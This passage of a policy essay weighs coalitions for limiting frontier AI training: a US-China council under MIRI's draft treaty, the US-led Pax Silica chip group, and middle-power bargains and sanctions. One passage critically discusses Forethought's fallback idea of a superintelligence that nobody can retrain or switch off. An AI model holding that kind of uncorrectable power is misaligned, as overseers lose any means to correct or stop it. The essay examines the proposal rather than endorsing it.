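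But the naval and nuclear powers could expect their races to go on indefinitely, at great cost to both sides. Trump's remark suggests that he expects somebody to win the AI race, and a government that expects to win has less reason to settle. Scher and colleagues would answer that nobody wins if superintelligence escapes human control. That gives the two governments a reason to settle only if both leaders believe it, and Scher and colleagues themselves say that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

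The conflict of interest would also continue after signing. If a new training method made runs of 10^24 FLOP dangerous, the director-general could lower the limit, but the old limit would return after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved the change. A government whose companies wanted the higher limit could restore it by withholding consent. A third Council member without a frontier developer could not prevent this, because the consensus rule would let it block a looser limit but not impose a tighter one. It would be better to make emergency cuts permanent unless the whole Council voted to reverse them.

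The reply therefore partly succeeds. Rivals can write rules that bind themselves, and each has good reason to check that the other complies. But the draft does too little to stop them from leaving the limits unchanged as the technology improves, and other countries would have no vote to oppose this.

### No agreed limit on training

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted a limit on training, even after three summits in a year. Frudd reports that Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". MIRI's draft would probably fail that test, since MIRI concedes that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up the American lead.

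They also concede that the political will does not yet exist, and propose building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods would fit that first stage. Opinion in Washington could change too. In late November, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development, according to VOA.

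The difficulty with a staged approach is the time it takes to negotiate. The START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If a training agreement took half as long, and the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, that requirement would fall about 140-fold before the limits took effect. A two-member Council might amend an agreement quickly, but that would not speed up the initial negotiation.

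Supporters of the developer rule can fairly say that any limit on American and Chinese training needs the consent of Washington and Beijing, whoever else belongs to the coalition. This is true of limits that the two governments enforce on their own companies, but a group of chip suppliers could try to slow training without asking either government. The need for their consent is therefore a bigger problem for the developer rule than for its rival. This defense of the rule does not succeed for now. Talks between the two governments show that they can discuss AI risks while they compete, but neither has yet offered to give up any training.

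### The missing chipmakers

A two-state agreement would also leave out most of the companies whose products it has to track. MIRI's draft calls for monitors in the factories that make or package high-bandwidth memory and AI processors, and for tracking EUV machines. Most of this manufacturing takes place in South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, where neither Washington nor Beijing can send inspectors on its own authority.

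The United States and China could begin with the chips already installed on their own territory. Scher and colleagues argue that the largest data centres, with more than 100,000 H100s or the equivalent, are hard to hide because of their size and power use. They think intelligence services could probably also find sites with about 10,000. For smaller sites, each government could use sales records and mandatory reporting at home. None of this needs the cooperation of a chokepoint state, so the reply holds for chips that are already installed.

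The argument is weaker for new supply. The paper expects nearly all states to join, and its draft agreement allows the Council to add states with special leverage. Taiwan would not sign, but the paper would encourage it to declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Staying outside would hurt some supplier states. If the Netherlands joined and South Korea did not, for example, the agreement would normally bar ASML from selling new machines to Samsung and SK hynix. But this threat depends on the Netherlands joining first and giving up some of ASML's sales.

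Under the agreement, the supplier states, including Taiwan, would also have to open their factories to monitors and let the Council decide which chipmaking machines their companies could sell. The Council could cap the number of AI chips produced worldwide each year, which would cost TSMC and SK hynix some of their most profitable business. A government asked to accept these terms would have good reason to demand a vote.

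## The case for a US-led group of chip suppliers

A coalition of chip suppliers would give the supplier governments votes from the start. A US-led version would need five members: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Together they could deny an outsider most of what it needs to train frontier models. The outsider could not buy processors from Nvidia, have TSMC make chips it had designed itself, buy high-bandwidth memory from SK hynix or equip a factory with ASML's EUV machines.

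Holding several chokepoints also protects the group against a breakthrough at any one of them. If an outsider had an independent 30 percent chance of replacing each of four inputs within five years (EUV machines, photoresist, advanced fabrication and memory), its chance of replacing all four would be less than 1 percent. China's real odds are better than that, because it is working on several of these inputs at once and a partial replacement may be enough to keep going. SMIC's 7nm chips can already replace TSMC's for some uses, at a higher cost. Even so, a group with four chokepoints is safer than one that relies on ASML alone.

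The five governments are also used to working together. The Netherlands and Japan announced their controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023, a few months after the United States restricted its own exports to China. None of the five sees another as its main rival. If each had a veto and a 90 percent chance of accepting a given change, all five would agree 59 percent of the time. The United States and China would agree 36 percent of the time if rivalry cut their chances to 60 percent each.

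### Access to chips in return for rules

A US-led group of chip suppliers could sell to states that accept rules on how they use the chips. If it only refused to sell, it would push outsiders towards Chinese suppliers. Haydn Belfield (2025) uses this idea in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI*. The "NPT for AI" is a non-proliferation arrangement that would be built around the states that already control chip exports.

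The proposal is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for keeping the right to civilian nuclear technology. In an AI version, chips would take the place of reactors and fuel. The suppliers would require a licence for every large shipment. A state that wanted a large data centre would declare where its chips were, report large training runs, admit inspectors and promise not to resell or rent the chips to anyone outside the arrangement. The suppliers would deliver in batches, and if the state broke its promises, they would withhold the next batch, spare parts and repairs.

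A state gains from this bargain if

value of AI capacity with the group's chips − cost of the rules > value of the capacity it could build without them

The United Arab Emirates would probably accept the bargain, because it has no advanced chipmaker and could build little without foreign suppliers. Limits on frontier training would also barely affect its developers, which are far from the frontier. China would probably refuse, because it already has a large stock of chips and its own chip industry, and the limits would hold back Chinese companies that are only months behind American ones. The bargain is therefore better at keeping new countries out of the race than at slowing China, the main rival already in it.

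While demand for AI chips exceeds supply, a promise of delivery is worth a great deal. If Chinese factories began to export good AI chips in large numbers, every state would depend less on the US-led group, which would have to ask for less in return for its chips.

The bargain also wouldn't bind the leading developers, because American companies would get their chips without accepting any conditions unless Washington imposed the same rules at home. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar imbalance, but it at least commits the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. A chip arrangement would need a similar promise from the United States, or other states could reasonably see it as a way to protect the American lead.

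### What the partners' laws allow

Most of the licensing powers needed for such a bargain already exist. CSIS found that all four partners can control advanced chips and chipmaking equipment under their own laws, and Japan has also applied its licensing to chemicals.

Gaps in the suppliers' controls would make violations harder to punish. If one company misused its chips, the four supplier governments would want to cut it off without punishing its whole country, but as of early 2025 they had little experience barring specific Chinese firms. A company could also get around its government's ban by supplying the customer from a factory abroad, much as Japanese chemical makers did in South Korea. And a state that broke its promises might lose access to new machines while the partners' engineers kept its old ones running, unless the partners also restricted servicing.

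The United States can close much of this gap because its foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology or software, and American chip design software is hard to avoid. This is a strong reason for it to lead the group. But its partners would then depend on American law to make their own promises effective, and they could hardly enforce the arrangement against a buyer that the United States wanted to supply.

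### How Pax Silica grew

Pax Silica is the closest existing example of such a group. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 under Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed the founding declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories by August 2026.

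Accounts differ on when the Netherlands joined, but it attended the launch in Washington without signing. KBS World's *Pax Silica* names it and the United Arab Emirates as the two non-signatories among the eight countries that came. Fortune's *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica AI* (2025) also counted both among the non-signatories at the end of December. *The Netherlands joins US-led push to secure AI and chip supply chains* (van Gerven, 2025), published five days after the launch, reported that the Netherlands had already joined.

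The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed six months later. *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), published on 24 June, dates the signing to "today" and his announcement of the decision to 23 July, an obvious slip. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) puts the signing on Tuesday, which was 23 June. The article appeared on Wednesday morning in the Netherlands, before dawn in Washington, so 23 June is more likely.

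The Netherlands was one of many countries to join Pax Silica. The European Commission signed for the EU, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), but the Dutch government still decides on ASML's export licences. Germany and Greece also signed. Helberg said at a summit in Washington on 25 June that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would bring the total to 22, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

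Pax Silica lost some of the advantage of a small group as it grew. Durante, an academic at the National University of Singapore whom Fortune interviewed, had argued that a few founders could coordinate more easily on sensitive issues. If each of 25 members had a veto and the same 90 percent chance of accepting a proposal, all of them would agree only 7 percent of the time. Pax Silica avoids this problem by letting members choose what to sign.

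Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reported that Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to follow within days. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) adds the European Commission to the list.

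It is unclear whether any of them did. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still reported ten signatories on 3 December, but the site is little known and may have relied on the original announcement. The Dutch signature is best treated as unconfirmed.

### Which members hold a chokepoint

The table compares the main members, and Taiwan, with what the chokepoint rule requires.

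| State | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, December 2025 | Yes | Chokepoint: chip design and design software |
| Japan | Yes, December 2025 | Yes | Chokepoint: photoresist and coating machines |
| South Korea | Yes, December 2025 | Yes | Chokepoint: high-bandwidth memory |
| Netherlands | Yes, June 2026 | No, but expected | Chokepoint: EUV machines |
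| Taiwan | No | No | Chokepoint: advanced fabrication and packaging |
| Germany | Yes, June 2026 | No, but expected | Part of a chokepoint: EUV mirrors |
| United Kingdom | Yes, December 2025 | Yes | AI research |
| Israel | Yes, December 2025 | Yes | Chip design and cybersecurity skills |
| Australia | Yes, December 2025 | Yes | Minerals |
| Singapore | Yes, December 2025 | Yes | Port and logistics |
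| Qatar, UAE | Yes, January 2026 | Yes | Money, energy and data centres |
| India | Yes, February 2026 | Yes | Engineers and a large market |
| Kazakhstan | Yes, June 2026 | No | Minerals |
| Panama | Yes, June 2026 | No | Shipping route |

Only three of the ten governments that signed in San Francisco hold a chokepoint. The Netherlands, which has authority over ASML, and Taiwan, which has authority over TSMC, did not sign. Pax Silica includes four of the five essential states, all but Taiwan, which has attended meetings without joining. Most of Pax Silica's other members would not qualify under the chokepoint rule.

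Some of those other members are still useful to a supplier group. China can respond to a chip ban by withholding rare earths, and new sources of minerals would weaken that threat. Jewish Insider reports that the United States and Kazakhstan plan a joint economic zone to protect mineral supplies. Countries with data centres matter because a developer that cannot import chips may be able to rent them abroad. Gulf governments could help enforce the November 2026 US restrictions on such rentals by checking who rents computing time in their countries.

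Panama's part could help track chips. At the June summit Helberg promised $50 million for PaxPass, an application whose stated purpose so far is to speed up the movement of AI goods between members. Bureaucracy Times describes the Panama project as cargo verification and asks how Washington will pay for it and monitor it. If customs officers recorded the serial number of every AI processor that passed through, the system could start a chip registry. But most chips going from Asian factories to American or Gulf data centres need not pass through Panama.

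States such as Panama could help as associates without a vote on export rules. Requiring their consent would slow the coalition and give it no new power to withhold chips.

### No duty to limit training

The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), agree on what they want to protect and resolve to set up working groups. The declaration doesn't require any government to license, report, inspect or stop a training run. The signatories call safeguarding sensitive technologies "a shared endeavor" and stress cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves each government with whatever controls it already has.

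The definition of sensitive technologies is broad enough that the signatories could later apply it to stolen model weights, or to chips that a buyer uses for forbidden training. It covers goods, software, knowledge and the means of production, and includes technologies whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could pose significant economic and security risks. But the signatories would have to agree on what training is forbidden, and the text contains no computing threshold, list of dangerous abilities or inspection procedure.

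Such rules might come from a working group on AI security and resilience, one of five the State Department has proposed. In San Francisco, officials discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The UAE's delegate also talked with the president of CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, about protecting models from end to end. Such protection could make models harder to steal, but it would not limit how capable developers make them.

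Another proposed group deals with "pro-innovation policy frameworks", an aim that conflicts with the chips-for-rules bargain. In June, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit* (2026) describes it as a shared understanding on promoting innovation and cooperation. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration on regulatory policy* (2026), the signatories committed to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. In return for access to American technology, Washington wants secure supply chains and light regulation. A coalition to restrain training could use the same members and offer, but it would have to reverse the policy of light regulation.

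### Promises without legal force

Pax Silica's members could also ignore what they have signed. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* points out that participation rests on a non-binding declaration that requires no payments and imposes no legal restrictions. The American fund behind it is also small, at $250 million, while five American technology companies were on course to spend about 2,800 times as much in 2026.

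Supporters can reply that export controls do not need a treaty. Once the Dutch government requires a licence to export a machine, ASML has to comply, whether or not the international agreement behind the decision is binding. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 were national measures, and they took effect within six months of their announcement. A binding agreement among 25 states would probably have taken much longer.

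This reply works for controls that each government already wants, but less well when a control costs money and a competitor could take the sale. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling immersion machines while Japan let Nikon sell its own, the Netherlands would lose business and the buyer would still get machines. Each government therefore needs some assurance that the others will apply the same control. Membership in Pax Silica did not provide it, since the Dutch government joined in the same week it was lobbying against an American bill on ASML's sales to China.

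Buyers also need assurance that supply will continue, since they open their data centres to inspectors in return for chips. If one supplier state can reverse its policy after an election, buyers have less reason to accept inspections or to give up on Chinese alternatives. A short binding agreement among the five chokepoint holders, covering a common control list and the conditions for delivery, would strengthen the bargain more than adding signatories to the wider declaration.

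### China outside the group

Even if every supplier cooperated, the group could only withhold chips and machines from Chinese developers, not tell them what to do. Beijing also rejects the idea behind the group. The day after the signing, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to exclusive groupings (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

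American officials say that the initiative is open in principle. At the launch, the State Department said the initiative aimed to reduce dependence on suppliers that could apply pressure, and denied wanting to isolate any country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The San Francisco text does not name China. A supplier group could therefore offer China, like everyone else, more chips in return for verified limits on training.

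American policy has not used sales in this way. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reported that Helberg defended the approval of some Nvidia exports to China as support for American leadership and the spread of technology. It mentions no Chinese promise about training. Beijing has little reason to accept rules if Chinese developers can get chips anyway. The tighter restrictions of November 2026 restore some pressure, but a sudden ban with no stated conditions for lifting it does not give China a reason to change its behaviour either.

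Denial also exposes the members to retaliation. Korea JoongAng Daily warned before the Shenzhen meeting that China could tighten its rare-earth controls if the talks failed, and the US-China tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A cut-off would also hurt the chokepoint states, whose factories use these materials. Pax Silica's mineral projects should help eventually, but mines and refineries take years to build. For now, the group can slow the growth of Chinese computing power, but any direct limit on Chinese training still needs Beijing's consent.

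### The rival organisation

China has its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which it proposed in July 2025, five months before the American initiative Pax Silica began. This timing is inconsistent with critics' claim that the organisation is a reaction to Pax Silica, though Pax Silica may still have sharpened the competition for members. The US government maintains that a partner cannot substantively join both.

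Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to the Chinese-led organisation and have also signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Neither holds a chokepoint, so the supplier group could still deny chips if they left, but it would lose Kazakhstan's minerals and Singapore's help in monitoring shipments.

The rival body matters more for the states that the group hopes to recruit. If China offered them chips, open models and help with data centres without inspections, the group would have to offer something better. American officials can reasonably worry that a country in both organisations might pass restricted technology to Beijing. But under a ban on joint membership, a country could lose its chip supply for joining the rival body even if it admitted inspectors and kept its chips out of Chinese hands. It might then buy from Huawei with no inspections. A coalition that wants to limit frontier training would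 do better to accept members of both organisations as long as they follow the rules on chips.

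## The case for chip suppliers acting without the great powers

Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could also use their chokepoints without the United States, either to bargain with Washington and Beijing or to restrain them. The case for doing so grew stronger in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign users' access to two frontier models with almost no warning.

Winter-Levy recounts that Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, a US government directive led the company to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use, for all its customers. The directive banned access by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government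 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found a jailbreak that, it said, gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. In late June the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began to restore access the next day, 19 days after the directive. The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, a restriction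 it later dropped.

This suggests that allies' access to AI depends on decisions they have no part in, though it is only weak evidence that Washington wants to deprive them of it, since American customers lost access too. Gold attributes the end of the controls to talks between Anthropic and US officials, and doesn't mention allied governments. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) concludes that the real chokepoint in frontier AI is legal authority over the company that owns the model. The chip suppliers lack that authority, so they would have to bargain with what they control.

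### Chips in return for access

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, proposed such a bargain before the June directive. The proposal is written for *middle powers*, advanced economies other than the United States and China. They would keep sending chips and chipmaking equipment to the United States, and in return could buy frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies. Their armed forces would get comparable access.

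The bargain relies on American competition with China. Forethought thinks it is unclear which of the two will develop superintelligence first, so the United States needs its suppliers. If Washington refused to share its models, the suppliers would threaten to sell to China instead. Forethought concedes that such a threat is far outside what governments now consider acceptable, and that it can win access only if it is credible, which requires China to offer the suppliers its own frontier models.

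The United States does better by sharing its models if

cost of sharing < probability that the suppliers carry out their threat × cost of losing their supplies

If losing the supplies would be ten times as bad for the United States as sharing, Washington should share whenever it thinks the chance of losing them is above 10 percent. Even a doubtful threat might therefore work while American developers depend heavily on foreign factories. It would stop working once the United States could replace those factories.

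Forethought expects that moment to come, because a country with superintelligence might no longer need allies. It therefore suggests that the suppliers eventually demand kill switches on American data centres, so they could destroy the sites if the United States broke its promise. Washington would be very unlikely to agree. Hackers could also target a kill switch, and an ally could trigger it by mistake.

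As a fallback, middle powers would ask the United States to build a superintelligence that refuses to help the country attack or subjugate them. Forethought acknowledges that this promise would bind only if nobody could retrain, replace or switch off the system, which would mean permanently giving military and political power to an AI. An inspector would also have to judge whether any combination of people and other AI systems could overpower it, and nobody knows how to do that.

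Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has a less confrontational plan. His *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* advises each country to find a sector that stands between AI progress and its real-world effects, and to build its economic and foreign policy around that sector. Some of these bottlenecks are the familiar chip inputs, while others arise after a model has produced its output. An AI system might design a new drug, for example, but somebody still has to run the trials and build the factory. The plan therefore applies to many countries that would fail the chokepoint test.

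A bottleneck gives a country leverage only while it stays scarce and under that country's control. Leicht wants governments to screen foreign purchases of companies that hold bottlenecks, since American investors may recognise their value first. He also wants factories modernised so that they work well with frontier models. Otherwise the United States would have a reason to rebuild the same capacity at home.

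80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, interviewed Leicht a week into the June cut-off. He favoured deals with AI companies over treaties with Washington, because an unrelated political quarrel could derail a treaty. A country would build data centres and offer the capacity to an American developer. In return, the developer would sell in that country any model it sold in the United States. The developer would also have a commercial reason to lobby against restrictions. But Anthropic complied with the June directive immediately although it disagreed with it, so a company's support may shorten a cut-off without preventing it.

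If the bargain failed, Leicht thinks the only real insurance would be a frontier model that the allies built themselves, at a cost of roughly $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American companies were on course to spend in 2026. The project would need about three million advanced Nvidia chips, which Washington could block. To get them, the allies might have to threaten to withhold lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory. Leicht doubts that any of this will happen. If it did, it would add another frontier developer to the race.

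Winter-Levy uses two variables to explain when a supply position matters most: the speed of frontier progress and the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. In the "Chokepoint World" scenario, progress is fast and the gap is large. This happens if more computing power keeps bringing large gains, developers stop rivals from copying their models and methods, and the United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls. Washington would then have the means and the motive to keep the best models for itself. For some middle powers, the best response may be to hold something the American AI industry needs.

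Conditions in late 2026 only partly match this scenario. Progress is fast, but the best Chinese models are probably four to seven months behind, and anyone can download many of them. A country that can fall back on a good open model loses less when Washington cuts it off, so it has less reason to risk a trade war over access. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes that a bloc of middle powers threaten to move to open-weight models or European chip designs if the United States restricts access. This threat would be easier to carry out than a threat to sell to China, but it would hurt the United States less.

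An access bargain would not limit frontier training, because the suppliers would keep selling chips to American developers. If it broke down, Chinese developers would get more chips. Forethought lists pressure for a pause among the benefits of stronger middle powers, but it also warns that more powers could mean more racing. Instead of access, the suppliers could demand limits on training, but then they could not threaten to supply the other side and would have to withhold chips from both.

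### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

A group of researchers has drafted a middle-power agreement along these lines. It aims to stop every country, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence, and it does not assume that either will join at first. The researchers reason that a middle power cannot win the race itself. It can ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its independence, but it would have no control over whether the winner kept the technology safe. They therefore argue that preventing superintelligence would serve most middle powers better.

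The drafters suggest borrowing Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft treaty for inspections and limits on training. MIRI's draft has numerical limits on computation, which helps with another of Leicht's doubts, that a ban on superintelligence is too vague to enforce. Leicht would prefer a ban on closed loops in which AI systems improve their successors, because governments could hardly monitor such loops.

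The middle-power agreement adds a way to put pressure on states that refuse the limits. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. If Japan joined while the United States stayed out, a Japanese company could lose access to American models because of its own government's policy. Members would therefore suffer much the same loss that an access bargain is meant to prevent, and a government that joined mainly to protect its economy would have little reason to stay.

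The penalties would increase as an outsider's research became more dangerous. Members would begin with stricter export controls, move on to targeted sanctions and broad embargoes, and finally cut the outsider off from their economies altogether. The agreement would specify which research triggers which penalty, so outsiders would know the consequences in advance. All members would act simultaneously, so that none would be singled out for retaliation as the first to move.

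In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Scher and colleagues also allow force in their treaty, but only through narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence, and only after other methods have failed. None of the four chokepoint states has nuclear weapons, so a threat of force against the United States or China would need support from a nuclear power such as France, Britain or India. Even with that support, the threat might start a war that the members could not win.

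The drafters hope that force will be unnecessary. As membership grows, staying outside does a country more harm, and either superpower could badly damage the other by joining first. But the first to join would have to stop its own advanced research before knowing whether the other would follow. An embargo by all the members might offset that risk if it slowed the other superpower enough, which is more plausible while both are still far from superintelligence.

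Once a government thinks superintelligence is only a few years away, it may accept enormous economic losses for a chance to win. The drafters admit that sanctions alone might then fail, but argue that economic measures would still slow the superpowers' programmes and give the members time to prepare a military deterrent. This is a strong reason to start early, but the agreement's start condition makes that difficult.

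### The 20 percent condition

The agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. The drafters chose this level so that members would not suffer the harms of confrontation while too weak to gain from it, and so that middle powers could reach it without a superpower.

The four chokepoint states fall far short of it. According to International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025, they produced about $8.3 trillion of the world's $117 trillion in economic output at market exchange rates, or 7 percent. They had about 216 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or a little under 3 percent, according to United Nations figures for the same year. The table uses the same figures to show what other states would add.

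| Signatories | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | 7% | 3% |
| The four and the rest of the EU | 24% | 8% |
| The four and India | 11% | 20% |
| The four, India, Germany, Britain and France | 21% | 23% |

Adding the rest of the EU would more than close the gap in GDP, but the population gap is harder to close. The four need about 1.4 billion more people, and India is the only country outside China with that many. Without India, even a group of the four, the rest of the EU, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil would only just approach 20 percent of the world's population.

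The smallest practical group is therefore eight governments: the four chokepoint states plus India, Germany, Britain and France. Apart from Germany's EUV mirrors and lasers, the last four would bring little that American or Chinese chipmakers could not replace. *Capability club*, a paper from the European think tank ECFR, suggests a wider group for AI cooperation: the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Together they have about a third of world GDP and 27 percent of the world's people, so they would pass both tests without Taiwan.

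A coalition could even qualify without any of the four. India, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, Brazil and Australia together have about 22 percent of world GDP and 25 percent of its population. They could threaten a costly embargo, but TSMC, SK hynix and ASML could go on supplying American developers. Taiwan and the Netherlands each have only about 1 percent of world GDP, so they count for little in a test of economic weight, even though a chip blockade would depend on them.

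MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access can prevent superintelligence even if some countries don't join. Such a coalition would need the United States to join, since American companies design most of the chips and run much of the cloud.

A few chokepoint states could enforce export controls on chips, but a trade embargo needs large markets. The Netherlands can license ASML's exports by itself, but it could not impose the agreement's import restrictions alone, because the EU sets trade policy for its members.

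The drafters would do better to require chip control as well as economic weight. For example, the export controls could start when three of the four chokepoint states had signed, and the sanctions and embargoes when the whole group passed 20 percent. Under this plan, though, the first signatories would face American and Chinese retaliation before they had many partners to share the burden.

### Pressure on one member at a time

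Critics object that the agreement assumes its members would bear retaliation together, but the United States could press them separately. Washington could offer South Korea a tariff exemption, threaten Japan with the loss of military support, and wait for one of them to leave. If Germany left the group of eight in the table, for instance, the group's share of world GDP would fall to 17 percent.

Washington has many ways to apply pressure. Brookings expects that it could threaten tighter terms in cloud contracts or tariffs on semiconductors, even in response to a cooperative middle-power project. Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter that rules out membership of "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Because the letter does not name China, Brookings thinks the wording could also cover an independent group of allies. Reuters could not establish whether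 the letter would be sent.

Brookings concludes that middle powers should keep their positions in the chip supply chain as a reason for mutual restraint, and that these positions "should not be treated as instruments of pressure". It recommends that they stockpile chips, use several suppliers, and run software that can move between cloud companies. These measures would make a cut-off less painful and help a government hold out if it later chose a confrontation, but they would not limit what American or Chinese developers train.

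The drafters call this a good objection and say they had no time to address it in their first version. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that leave. They also argue that members must be deeply convinced of the danger, because Washington could easily buy off a government with weaker motives. A government that expected superintelligence to cause human extinction, or to leave its country permanently under American or Chinese control, would be much harder to tempt.

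Both replies can be put in one condition. A member stays if

cost of American pressure < penalty for leaving + value it places on the protection lost if it leaves

The four chokepoint states have 7 percent of world GDP and the United States has 26 percent, so they could not match American pressure with ordinary trade penalties. Withholding the inputs they sell one another would be a stronger penalty. TSMC and SK hynix both need Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. If Taiwan left the group, the others could deny TSMC photoresist, spare parts and Korean memory, and the United States could not replace most of these quickly. A member that imposed this penalty would lose one of its best customers, so the threat's credibility depends on how seriously that member takes the danger from frontier AI.

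The chip blockade itself might survive some defections, because an AI processor needs inputs from several of these states. If Washington had an independent 60 percent chance of winning over each of the four, it would win over all four only 13 percent of the time. The true chance of the blockade failing would be higher, because Micron could replace some of the Korean memory, TSMC could keep using the ASML machines it already has, and each remaining government would have less reason to hold out after the first defection.

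Treaty penalties are easier to secure than conviction that frontier AI is dangerous, and voters who doubt the danger could elect a government that leaves the coalition despite the penalties. Governments worried mainly about losing American models would probably accept guaranteed access to them. Washington could offer this to one supplier country at a time, giving up little, and training would continue.

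## The case for including both, and the problem of seating Taiwan with China

Chip suppliers cannot order an American or Chinese developer to stop training, and the United States and China cannot send inspectors into most of the factories that make the chips. A coalition that included both developer states and chokepoint states could divide the work. Developer states would accept limits on training and open their data centres to inspectors. Chokepoint states would report new chips and refuse to supply anyone who did not accept the limits.

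MIRI's draft treaty leaves room for both developer home states and chip chokepoint holders. Scher and colleagues expect that its two-member Council may later include states with "specific leverage over AI development", but they don't say which. In an essay on countries that refuse to join, MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players alongside the two great powers because they control crucial links in the supply chain. Japan and South Korea would qualify by the same reasoning.

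Voting would slow a combined coalition, though a key player does not necessarily get a vote. With the same illustrative odds as before (60 percent each for the United States and China, 90 percent for everyone else), a Council of all eight developer and chokepoint states would agree only 19 percent of the time. Decisions would be faster if each group voted only on its own job. The United States and China would set the training limits, and the chip suppliers would decide how to record and check deliveries. China would object if its rivals alone could cut off its chip supply, so the agreement would have to guarantee supply to every member that kept to the limits.

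### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Article VI of MIRI's draft sets out most of the suppliers' job, which is to let monitors follow each chip from the factory through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. A related article requires each government to give 14 days' notice before chips move and to wait for the technical body's approval. Each government must also keep a register of its larger groups of chips, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where they exist, and update it every 90 days.

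The two kinds of member could then check each other's figures:

missing chips = chips produced − chips in declared data centres − chips in transit − chips in small permitted groups − chips certified as destroyed

The chokepoint states would supply most of the first number and the developer states most of the others, so neither could hide a large diversion alone. Memory sales give a second estimate of production. Nvidia's B200 processor uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so eight million stacks sold for that model should mean about a million processors, minus those spoiled in packaging.

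Such an estimate would catch only large frauds. A 1 percent error could hide 10,000 missing processors. According to Scher and colleagues, 10,000 of the older H100 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP, the level above which their draft bans training, in 1.2 days. Monitors would therefore have to count individual chips.

They think this is feasible because few plants are involved. When they wrote in 2025, most AI chips came from versions of TSMC's 5nm process, which probably only two or three plants could run. AI processors are also easy to distinguish from the phone chips that similar plants make, since they have far more high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. The list of plants would need regular updates as designers move to finer processes and TSMC builds abroad. By May 2026, one of TSMC's six planned plants in Arizona was running, according to the Stimson Center's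 *All-In on AI* (2026).

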